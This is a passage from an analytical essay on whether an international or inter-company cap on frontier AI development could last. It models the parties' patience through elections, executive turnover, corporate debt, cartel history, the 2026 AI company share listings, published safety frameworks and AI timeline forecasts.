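Senate approval takes two-thirds of the senators voting, so only treaties with support in both parties get through. Those treaties would probably have lasted longer even without a vote, so their survival is weak evidence that the vote itself protects an agreement. The finding that ratification did not reduce alliance violations is consistent with this. The arms treaties also restricted a Soviet or Russian arsenal that both parties feared, while the Iran and Paris agreements divided the parties from the start.

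The Iran deal shows how a change of president can undo an agreement that the other side was keeping. Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was meeting its nuclear commitments. Iran stayed within the main limits for about a year and then began to exceed them.

Elections can also delay a response to a violation, since an outgoing government may leave a difficult response to its successor, and the new government needs time to decide. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2014 but did not leave the treaty until 2019, under the next president.

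US AI rules have already changed with the presidency. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A foreign government would have good reason to expect a new president to revoke an AI cap that rested only on a predecessor's signature.

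Leeds is more optimistic about democracies in general. Her study with Michaela Mattes of leadership changes from 1918 to 2018, described in Rice University's *New Rice book*, found that democracies had kept more consistent foreign policies than non-democracies. Leeds suggested that Trump's first-term reversals and Brexit might be exceptions, but she also raised the possible effects of polarisation. In trade, however, the study found that new leaders with different supporters changed patterns in democracies too. An AI cap that affected large companies and export markets might be more like trade than an alliance.

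### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The US Constitution bars Trump from being elected president again. If the United States and China signed a cap in July 2027, he would have less than 19 months left in office. Suppose the temptation to breach the cap were small and China would take a year to respond to a breach. A president who cared only about his own term would then be ready to breach it about a month after signing. If China would take six months to respond, such a president would not be ready to breach it until April 2028. Trump may care a great deal about his legacy or his party's prospects, but a Chinese negotiator could not be sure of that.

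Trump's position on AI has also shifted without any change of leader. *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (Associated Press, September 2026) reported that he dismissed fears that AI could destroy humanity. About two weeks later he signed the White House Accord. In early November he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that his government opposed any robust regulation (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). These statements are partly consistent, since someone can reject the worst fears and still accept light controls. But a rival that took each of them seriously would have revised its estimate of American policy several times in ten weeks. An estimate of h based only on election dates would leave out this kind of instability.

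The law firm WilmerHale reports in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterms and will take control in January 2027. A treaty would then need a Republican president's signature and enough votes from both parties in the Senate. This would make it harder to reach, but if it passed, a new president of either party would probably face more resistance to abandoning it.

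The winner of the 2028 election will inherit any agreement made before then. A cap would be better timed early in the next presidency, when the new president would have nearly four years left and could normally run again. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, places its agreement in 2029, but that agreement would still have to survive the elections of 2032 and 2036 before AI development restarts in 2040. If the White House changes party as often as it has since 1952, there is about an 82% chance of at least one change in those two elections. If half of such changes ended the agreement, it would have an even chance of reaching 2040.

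China's leader faces less pressure from the political calendar. In 2018 China removed the two-term limit on its presidency, and the more powerful post of Communist Party leader has no formal limit either. Xi Jinping has led the party since 2012 and is now 73. According to life tables, a man of that age has a yearly risk of death of roughly 3%. If we add 2% for illness, retirement or removal, which is little more than a guess, h is 0.05. If w is 0.5, the prospect of leaving office adds only about 0.025 to his ρ.

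China would not necessarily be the more reliable party. A secure leader has less to fear at home from breaking a promise, and the alliance data suggest that a Chinese successor with a different base of support would be more likely than an American one to break existing commitments. The risk from succession in China is probably lower in any given year but more serious when a handover comes. The party congress due in 2027 could bring a handover closer or make it clearer that Xi intends to stay.

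### When voters want restraint

Elections could help sustain a cap if voters are more cautious about AI than their leaders. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites polling by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the finding. Berkowitz reports that by September 2026, members of Congress had begun to see that cracking down on AI could win votes.

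Such voters could change a president's incentives considerably. Suppose a first-term president values a second term at 40 on the payoff scale, and voters would learn of a year-long breach before the election. In the small-temptation case, the breach gains 0.7, so exposure would deter it if it reduced the chance of re-election by just two percentage points. In the large-temptation case, the breach gains 17.5, so exposure would have to reduce the chance by about 44 points, and public opinion rarely moves that much over a single issue.

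The midterms are only modest evidence that voters will act on their caution about AI. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), in the AI policy publication Transformer, judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups that favour AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly, and Transformer thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely as a result. Elected politicians may respond to these results even if few voters chose a candidate because of AI.

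Voters can punish a president for breaching an agreement only if they know about the breach. If it takes a year to discover a breach, a president can begin one in the last year before an election without losing votes over it. Faster detection therefore lets voters find out in time, and it also lets the rival respond sooner. If voters learned that China had breached first, they might demand a race, even if they had supported the cap.

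In 2028, American voters will be able to reward or punish Trump's party but not Trump himself. The election could still restrain him if he wants his party to keep the White House, and candidates who promise to preserve a cap would give China more reason to expect the agreement to last. China has no comparable election, so its leaders would need another reason to keep their side of it.

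## Companies: investors and changes of management

A government that signs an AI cap needs its companies to comply, and the first caps may well be agreements between companies alone. Company managers depend on investors who can withhold money and on boards that can dismiss them, rather than on voters.

The formula for the effective discount rate, ρ ≈ r + h(1 − w) + q, also applies to companies. For a company, r is the return investors demand, h and w describe the chief executive instead of a political leader, and q includes the chance that new management drops the agreement.

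### Estimating r, h and w

Analysts usually estimate r by adding a premium for risk to the return on safe government bonds. Suppose safe bonds pay 2% after inflation, shares in general pay 5 points more, and an AI company's shares swing 1.8 times as much as the market. Then r is 0.02 + 1.8 × 0.05, or 0.11. Managers often demand more than this. *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates* (Poterba and Summers, 1995) found that the heads of large American companies required an average return of 12.2% after inflation from a new project.

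A start-up that depends on venture capital may face an r of 0.25 or more. Part of that figure reflects the risk that the start-up will fail, so including that risk in q as well would count it twice.

A reasonable starting point for h is 0.16. *How Has CEO Turnover Changed?* (Kaplan and Minton, 2012) found that 15.8% of large American companies changed chief executive each year between 1992 and 2007. Founders are harder to remove. Dario Amodei has run Anthropic since it began in 2021, and Sam Altman has run OpenAI since 2019 apart from five days in 2023. These records are too short to give a rate, so a value of 0.05 for companies run by founders is a guess.

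An executive's w is easier to estimate than a president's because contracts determine part of it. An executive who keeps a large block of shares for years after leaving still gains or loses with the company, while one who sells everything when leaving has only reputation and conscience as reasons to care about its future.

The values below are illustrative, and they leave out q.

| Company | r | h | w | ρ before q | Time horizon |
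|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder-controlled, with plenty of cash | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 8.3 years |
| Listed, with no controlling owner | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 4.7 years |
| Start-up that needs new money | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 2.4 years |

All three companies would easily keep a cap in the small-temptation case, where the limit on ρ is 2.29 with a six-month response lag. In the large-temptation case the limit is 0.16, and only the founder-controlled company would keep the cap. Even that company would not keep it if q were much above 0.04.

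### Cash that runs out and debts that fall due

The formula assumes that money gets gradually more expensive, but a company can also run out of it. A company that will close in m years whatever it does is like a selfish leader near the end of a term. In the small-temptation case, it keeps the cap only while m is more than about 1.47 times the response lag.

The problem is worse if breaking the cap would attract the money that saves the company. Suppose a company has two years of cash and faces the small-temptation payoffs with a one-year lag. If it keeps the cap, it earns 2.5 a year for two years, then nothing. If it breaches, it earns 3.2 in the first year and 1.0 every year after that. It breaches at any discount rate, even with a patient owner, because patience puts more weight on later years and the company survives into those years only if it breaches.

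Debt has a subtler effect, which Maksimovic (1988) worked out in *Capital Structure in Repeated Oligopolies*. If the company cannot pay its lenders, shareholders lose their shares but owe nothing more, because their liability is limited. Let b be the yearly payment to lenders. If b is below R, the company can pay it even during a race, so the payment lowers every payoff equally and the patience test stays the same.

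If b lies between R and C, a race bankrupts the company. The shareholders collect T − b in the year of the breach and nothing afterwards, compared with C − b every year under the cap. They keep the cap if

(C − b)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − b

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − b)

With the first example's payoffs of T = 10, C = 6 and R = 5, a payment of 5.5 raises the required δ from 0.80 to 0.89, because the lenders bear part of the punishment for a breach that the shareholders chose. With a one-year lag, a payment of 2 lowers the highest tolerable ρ from 1.15 to 0.54 in the small-temptation case, and from 0.082 to 0.028, a horizon of about 35 years, in the large-temptation case. If the payment b is above C, the company cannot afford the cap at all.

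Later evidence fits this. *Firm Financial Condition and Airline Price Wars* (Busse, 2002) found that airlines in worse financial condition were more likely to start price wars. *Capital Structure under Collusion* (Ferrés and colleagues, 2021) found that companies carried less debt while in a cartel, perhaps because they understood the problem.

For AI companies, contracts for computing power may matter more than loans. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that some of Anthropic's agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, while its customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. Anthropic also told investors that missing some obligations could trigger defaults elsewhere and bring debt repayments forward.

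The published totals for these commitments differ, probably because people count different contracts. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mills gives $750 billion in computing commitments. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share prospectus, puts the total at roughly $800 billion.

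If Anthropic had to pay $800 billion evenly over ten years, which is only an assumption, it would owe $80 billion a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. It would therefore need to grow, but it might still do so under a cap by finding more customers for its existing models. It also has time to grow, since Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in cash before the share sale and a positive cash flow in the first half of the year. The payments would be much harder to meet if a cap held revenue flat for several years.

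### Quarterly results

Critics of stock markets say that listed companies focus too much on the next quarter's earnings. The best-known evidence comes from *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005), a survey of 401 financial executives. Of these, 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55% said they would delay a new project for the same reason, even if that slightly reduced long-term value. To get smoother earnings, 78% said they would give up some long-term value.

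Studies of companies' behaviour point the same way as these questionnaire answers. In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015) found that listed American companies invest less than similar private ones and respond less to good opportunities. In *Equity Vesting and Investment*, Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017) found that investment grows more slowly when more of the chief executive's shares are about to vest, which frees the executive to sell them. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) compared companies that listed with others that filed to list and then withdrew. After listing, the quality of companies' own patents fell by about 40%, and many of their best inventors left.

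Kaplan (2018), in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, disputed the general complaint that companies focus too much on the short term. He pointed out that people have been making this complaint for decades, long enough for neglected investment to have reduced profits, but that corporate profits have been near record highs.

Quarterly pressure is more of a threat to limits on releasing AI models than to limits on training them. The executives in these studies were too reluctant to invest in the future, and a training run is such an investment, because the company pays for chips and electricity now and earns revenue months later. A manager who cares only about this quarter's profit might therefore welcome an agreement that cancels the run. But the same manager would be tempted to release a finished model that the agreement forbids, since the training is already paid for and customers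 would pay at once.

### When share-based pay favours restraint

Share prices can make managers more patient. Spagnolo (2000), in *Stock-Related Compensation and Product-Market Competition*, showed that paying managers in shares can help rival companies sustain collusion. Investors who foresee the punishment that follows a breach mark the shares down immediately, so the manager bears the future loss at once. If the company pays the shares late enough, the manager gains nothing from a breach, and collusion can survive at any discount factor.

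The first example shows how this works. Suppose investors want a 10% yearly return and a rival needs one year to respond.

| What investors know | Value of the shares |
|---|---|
| Both companies are keeping the cap | 6/0.10 = 60 |
| The company has just breached, and the rival will respond in a year | (10 + 50)/1.10 = 54.5 |
| The rival has responded | 5/0.10 = 50 |
| Profits have risen to 10, with no sign of a breach | 10/0.10 = 100 |

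An executive who planned to leave next year and whose bonus depended on this year's profit would breach the cap. If the same executive were paid in shares, they would adopt investors' longer horizon and keep to the cap, because the share price would fall from 60 to 54.5 as soon as investors learned of a breach.

The last row is the dangerous case, because the executive can sell at 100 if the breach is secret and investors think the extra profit will last. Share-based pay then rewards cheating more than a bonus would. Such pay supports a cap only if executives must hold their shares until after the rival is likely to have responded, when the price would be 50.

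Spagnolo's argument also depends on investors expecting a breach to draw a costly response. If they thought a breach would win the company a lead too large for rivals to answer effectively, its share price would rise on the news and share-based pay would encourage the breach.

In a later paper, *Managerial Incentives and Collusive Behavior* (2005), Spagnolo found that managers who prefer steady profits also find collusion easier to sustain. The executives in the survey by Graham and colleagues who would sacrifice long-term value for smoother earnings might also dislike the sudden jump and fall in profits that a breach brings.

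### Evidence from cartels

The history of cartels is the closest thing to a record of companies keeping promises that no court would enforce. Cartel members agree to limit production or keep prices up, though each could gain by cheating, and they usually have to monitor one another in secret.

In *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), a review of earlier research, Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels last about five years on average, though many collapse within a year and others survive for more than a decade. Cheating broke up some cartels, but new competitors and changing market conditions were bigger problems because members had to renegotiate their shares each time.

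Levenstein and Suslow's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011) examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities convicted between 1990 and 2007. These lasted about eight years on average, so roughly 12% ended each year, counting those that the authorities broke up. Cartels broke up sooner when the member companies' own discount rates rose, but market interest rates made no significant difference. *Price Fixing Hits Home* (2016), their later study of American price-fixing cases, did find more break-ups when real interest rates were high.

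The 2011 result suggests that a company's debts and cash are a better guide to whether it will keep an agreement than the central bank's interest rate, which is of little help on its own.

The same study found that cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand shifted broke up less often, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse on their own. Punishment may still be useful, because a threat that works never has to be carried out, and cartels that retaliated were probably in trouble already.

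Cartels are an imperfect guide to whether an AI cap would last. Economists can study only the cartels that someone discovered, and cartel members risk fines and prison, which gives them a reason to quit that a lawful AI cap would not. But restricting output reliably makes a cartel's members richer, and nobody knows whether an AI cap would do the same. It might, because frontier models are so expensive to train that companies could gain by agreeing to do less training. However, a company that cheated on an AI cap might keep its lead, whereas members of a collapsed price cartel return to ordinary competition.

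### The share listings of 2026

In the months before a company lists its shares, its managers have an unusually strong reason to show that they have the best model, because investors are about to decide what the company is worth. Insiders normally can't sell their shares until several months after the listing, so the end of that period is another date to watch.

OpenAI chose to delay going public, and in September Altman told Fortune that worries about AI safety made it an "ill-advised moment" for a listing. Ma (2026) reports in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that he also defended OpenAI's complicated structure, saying the company must be able to make decisions that are not obviously in its shareholders' interest. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, quote him as saying he is happy to do the safety work as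 a private company.

Safety may not fully explain the delay. Stan (2026) points out in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* that 2027 had been the likely date for months. In June the reported reason for waiting was that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation, and before that the finance chief had talked about 2027 or sooner. Safety may still have mattered, but the delay is weak evidence that OpenAI will give up money for it.

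Anthropic went ahead with its initial public offering, although Amodei had called in September for slower AI development. It published its prospectus on 26 October and sold shares at $83 each on 18 November, above the range of $70 to $78 that Anthropic (2026) had announced eight days earlier. Krudy (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* that the sale raised a record $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

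A chief executive can argue in public for slowing down and still raise a great deal of money. But Anthropic had not promised investors much restraint. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company will accept embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but will pace development only if the whole industry does. Its business plan centers on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to rivals if it fails. Mills reports that Anthropic also admitted its models' capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures.

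The valuation is some evidence that investors look beyond the next quarter. At the third quarter's revenue and adjusted operating margin of 11%, $1.5 trillion is about 200 times a year's operating profit. Next year's earnings alone would not justify that price, so investors were counting on profits far in the future. But those may be profits that only a winner of the race would earn, in which case even patient investors would oppose a cap.

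Some had warned that caution could cost Anthropic money. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slowed product releases. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said some investors might discount the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose.

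Customers may be less patient than shareholders. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the September pledges worried some of the start-ups that build products on these companies' models. A start-up that fears falling behind can switch suppliers within weeks, which makes it even less attractive for a company to restrain itself alone. This should matter much less if every major supplier is under the same cap, because customers would have no better supplier to switch to.

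The listing also took place in a falling market. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), attributed the fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

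Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day, even as American indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Within five days they had fallen below their IPO price of $83 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). On 27 November they rose 11% to close at $91.88 (Eastmoney, 2026, *周五反弹扭转全周跌势 Anthropic单日涨11%收复发行价*). These swings are too large and too quick to reflect any view about pacing.

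A large fall in share prices can come with only a small rise in r. If investors demand a return three percentage points above the growth they expect, a 25% fall in the price requires that gap to widen by only one point, to four. The greater danger is to companies that need to raise money soon. Investors worried about AI spending could also help a cap, since companies would be agreeing to spend less on training.

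### Replacing a cautious executive

So far we have assumed that h is the same whether or not the company keeps the cap. But keeping the cap could get the chief executive dismissed, especially if a rival's sales are growing faster.

Suppose keeping the cap adds 5 percentage points to the yearly chance of dismissal, and the executive values the job at 10 on the payoff scale. Restraint then lowers the executive's payoff by 0.5 a year, so C falls from 2.5 to 2.0. With a one-year lag, the highest tolerable ρ drops from 1.15 to 0.61 in the small-temptation case and from 0.082 to 0.054 in the large one. If the added risk were 15 percentage points, the executive would do no better under the cap than in a race, so no amount of patience would be enough to sustain restraint.

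Boards also dismiss executives for things outside their control. Kaplan and Minton found that turnover rises when a company does worse than its industry, but also when the industry or the whole stock market does badly. A long slump in AI shares could therefore lead boards to dismiss cautious chief executives even if their caution played no part in the slump.

Dismissal can also work in the other direction, when a board removes someone it considers reckless. People often remember OpenAI's dispute of November 2023 this way. OpenAI was then controlled by a nonprofit whose board had a duty to its mission, not to investors. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had a financial motive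 as well as loyalty, because a planned deal would have let them sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion.

Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. A law firm's review later concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about safety or the pace of development. The episode is therefore a poor test of whether a board can enforce a slowdown, but it is better evidence of the limits of a board's power. The directors could legally choose the chief executive, but the company was worth little without its staff and its main supplier of computing power, and both could leave.

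Employees don't always push for speed. The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* worked at frontier companies, and an Anthropic researcher resigned in September and publicly accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. If an executive broke a cap, employees might threaten to walk out, as they did to get Altman reinstated.

### Trusts, foundations and founders

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure that gives outside shareholders very little control. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the directors. The seven founders, through a company they own, hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic has five classes of common stock. Only one is for sale, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

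This should keep h low, because investors who dislike a cap cannot vote out the management. It also makes management's payoffs matter more than shareholders'. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Someone who believes that expects to lose more from a race than most shareholders do, and would accept a cap that they might reject.

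The trust is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Mowshowitz finds that the founders and employees together can overrule it, which is close to what happened informally at OpenAI in 2023. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), written before the listing, notes that the trust agreement is not public, so a rival cannot check how easily someone could dissolve the trust. Once enough founders leave, the trust takes over. Mowshowitz expects it to provide good general governance but doubts that it is really an AI safety body.

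OpenAI also kept its nonprofit in charge when it restructured in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the business, and under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, those directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. A director who wanted to keep a cap would have a strong legal basis for doing so, but nobody has tested since 2023 whether staff and investors would accept such a decision.

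Foundations have a longer record of owning companies in other industries. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) compared foundation-owned Danish companies with other Danish companies and found that they replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. All three differences should lower ρ. But most of these foundation-owned companies sell products such as beer and medicine in established markets, and they do not need tens of billions of dollars of new capital every year.

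Founder control protects a cap only as long as the founder is patient. If the founder decides that the race is nearly over, nobody can intervene. Founder control also does nothing about fixed payments, departing staff or customers who switch.

### What safety policies promise if a rival proceeds

A rival can learn something about a company's intentions from its published safety policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025, replaced in 2026) all allow the company to respond to what other companies do.

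| Policy | What happens if a rival proceeds |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, and announce the adjustment publicly. |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. |
| Meta, February 2025 | Its strictest category covers only models that "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a rival's equally dangerous model could take Meta's out of it. |
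| Anthropic, May 2025 | It might lower its required safeguards if a rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. It would then press the US government to regulate. |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It promises to delay development if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. |

These rules cover safeguards, not capability caps, but they resemble conditional cooperation because each company restrains itself while the others do. As threats, most are vague. They use words like "may" or "might", so a rival cannot be sure that a breach would draw a response. If the rival sees only a 50% chance of a response, the threat can still deter a breach in the small-temptation case, which requires at least 32%, but not in the large-temptation case, which requires at least 92%.

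Anthropic's 2026 policy change makes its promise depend on its position in the race. If two companies are nearly tied, each can honestly believe that the other is ahead, so neither has to delay. The policy is consistent with the prospectus and with the logic of the one-round game.

OpenAI's clause applies when a rival releases a dangerous system, so it would not cover a rival that trained one secretly and used it only inside its own company. The response lag for that kind of breach lasts until the rival releases the model or someone leaks its existence.

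## Beliefs that powerful AI is near

Executives with secure jobs, patient investors and plenty of cash may still give little weight to the later years of a cap, because they don't expect it to matter by then. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if AI's established trends continue for only another year or two, the result will probably be "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Anyone who believes this has reason to question whether an agreement signed today would still restrain anyone in 2030.

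In the formula for the effective discount rate ρ, the belief that powerful AI is near is part of q, the yearly chance that the agreement ends whatever the parties do. A short timeline also makes a breach more tempting, which is the bigger problem.

### From a timeline to a yearly chance

Forecasters usually give a timeline as a median, the date by which they see an even chance that AI of a stated level will exist. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, the chance that the AI has not arrived after t years is e^(−qt). At the median, m years away, this equals one half, so

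q = ln 2/m ≈ 0.69/m

A median arrival time of three years gives a q of about 0.23, and a median of ten years gives about 0.07. If a forecaster instead states a probability P of arrival within t years, q = −ln(1 − P)/t.

In the small-temptation case with a one-year response lag, a cap can survive a ρ of up to 1.15, and a median forecast of three years until powerful AI contributes only a fifth of that. In the large-temptation case with the same lag, the limit is 0.082. A ten-year median leaves almost no room under that limit for the discounting that comes from elections, investors and ordinary impatience, and a three-year median alone puts ρ at nearly three times the limit.

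The table shows the shortest median timeline that each case allows.

| Response lag | Small temptation, other causes add 0.10 to ρ | Large temptation, no other causes | Large temptation, other causes add 0.10 to ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 months | 1.4 years | 1.8 years |
| 6 months | 3.8 months | 4.2 years | 10.8 years |
| 12 months | 8.0 months | 8.4 years | None |
| 24 months | 17.6 months | 16.9 years | None |

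The forecast must be for an event that would end the cap. A decisive lead would end it because rivals could no longer respond effectively, but AI that outperforms most office workers would not do so by itself. Hardly anyone publishes forecasts of a decisive lead. Most published timelines are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. A decisive lead could come years after AGI, or before it if AI becomes highly capable at cyberattacks first.

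### What forecasters expected in late 2026

The shortest prominent timelines come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027. They mean AI that a company would rather have without any human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI.

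Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events, also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. In 2022, superforecasters had put the chance of AGI at only 1% by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050, according to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023).

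| Forecast | Chance of arrival | Implied yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in 2022 | 20.5% by 2050 | 0.008 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | About 20% by 2039 (25% of 80%) | 0.02 |
| Lifland and colleagues, low end | 35% before 2028 | 0.38 |
| Lifland and colleagues, high end | 65% before 2028 | 0.92 |

The two 2026 forecasts differ by a factor of about twenty or more. Lifland and colleagues forecast the harder milestone, so different definitions don't explain the gap. The panel answered six months before METR's report, which may account for some of it.

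So far, people who expected fast AI progress have made the more accurate forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were surveyed on when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

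Company leaders were the only group whose forecasts were mostly too optimistic, and they were not far off. Todd suggests that events they expected within six months took six to 18 months. If Amodei's "year or two" were extended by the same factor, it would become one to six years.

These scores mainly cover benchmarks and revenue. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now. Fast progress on tests is therefore only partial evidence that a decisive lead is close, since such a lead would have to work against a real rival.

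Forecasts can also change quickly. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. By April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes. Kokotajlo then gave an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, which implies a yearly chance of about 0.29. Less than three months later, all the forecasters thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely before 2028, which implies a yearly chance of at least 0.61.

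A government whose beliefs shifted like this could sign a cap in August and no longer want to keep it in November. Dal Bó's finding that cooperation is harder when patience fluctuates also applies here, even if the average forecast stays the same.

### What interest rates reveal about investors' timelines

Investors rarely publish AI timelines, but economists have tried to infer them from bond prices. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued that real interest rates (those after inflation) would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them, so borrowers must offer higher rates to attract savings. Real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low at the time, so the economists concluded that either transformative AI was far off or markets were badly wrong.

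The simplest version of this theory gives a rough ceiling on q. If investors think there is a fixed yearly chance of an outcome that makes money worthless to them, whether extinction or unlimited abundance, that chance adds directly to the real interest rate. A median wait of ten years would add about seven percentage points, and a median wait of three years about 23.

Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reported in August that American 30-year real yields were about 3%, near an 18-year high. Even if investors would otherwise lend at zero real interest, a 3% yield is consistent with at most a 3% chance each year that powerful AI arrives, which puts the median arrival at least 23 years away. So on this theory investors still do not share the AI Futures Project's timelines, unless they expect powerful AI to bring neither disaster nor abundance.

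It is also unclear how much of the rise in yields comes from expectations about AI. According to *Is It Real?* (Chinn 2026), most of the increase in ten-year yields since February was in real rates, so higher expected inflation is not the main explanation. But AI companies have been borrowing heavily, which raises rates whether or not anyone expects AGI. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies issued almost $220 billion of bonds in the first seven and a half months of 2026, Robertson reports, about twice the total for 2025, while the American government was running a deficit of about 6% of GDP.

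*AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026) reports the bank ING's estimate that AI explains about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields, mostly through expectations of growth. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government debt instead, because long-term yields did not fall when AI shares slumped in early November. That is a fair point against the idea that AI spending drives yields, but it rests on one week of trading. Investors who feared new data centre rules also may not have changed their minds about when AGI will arrive.

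The most detailed evidence comes from *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), which examined US government bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. On average, long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected AGI sooner. Chow and colleagues' theory would lead us to expect yields to rise at those times.

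Taken literally, the standard model implies that each release lowered investors' estimates of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi consider other explanations. Good news about AI might shift wealth to rich households that save more, or it might make the government's debts look safer. Kung and Paron raise the second possibility in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, as an alternative to reading the falls as bad news for growth.

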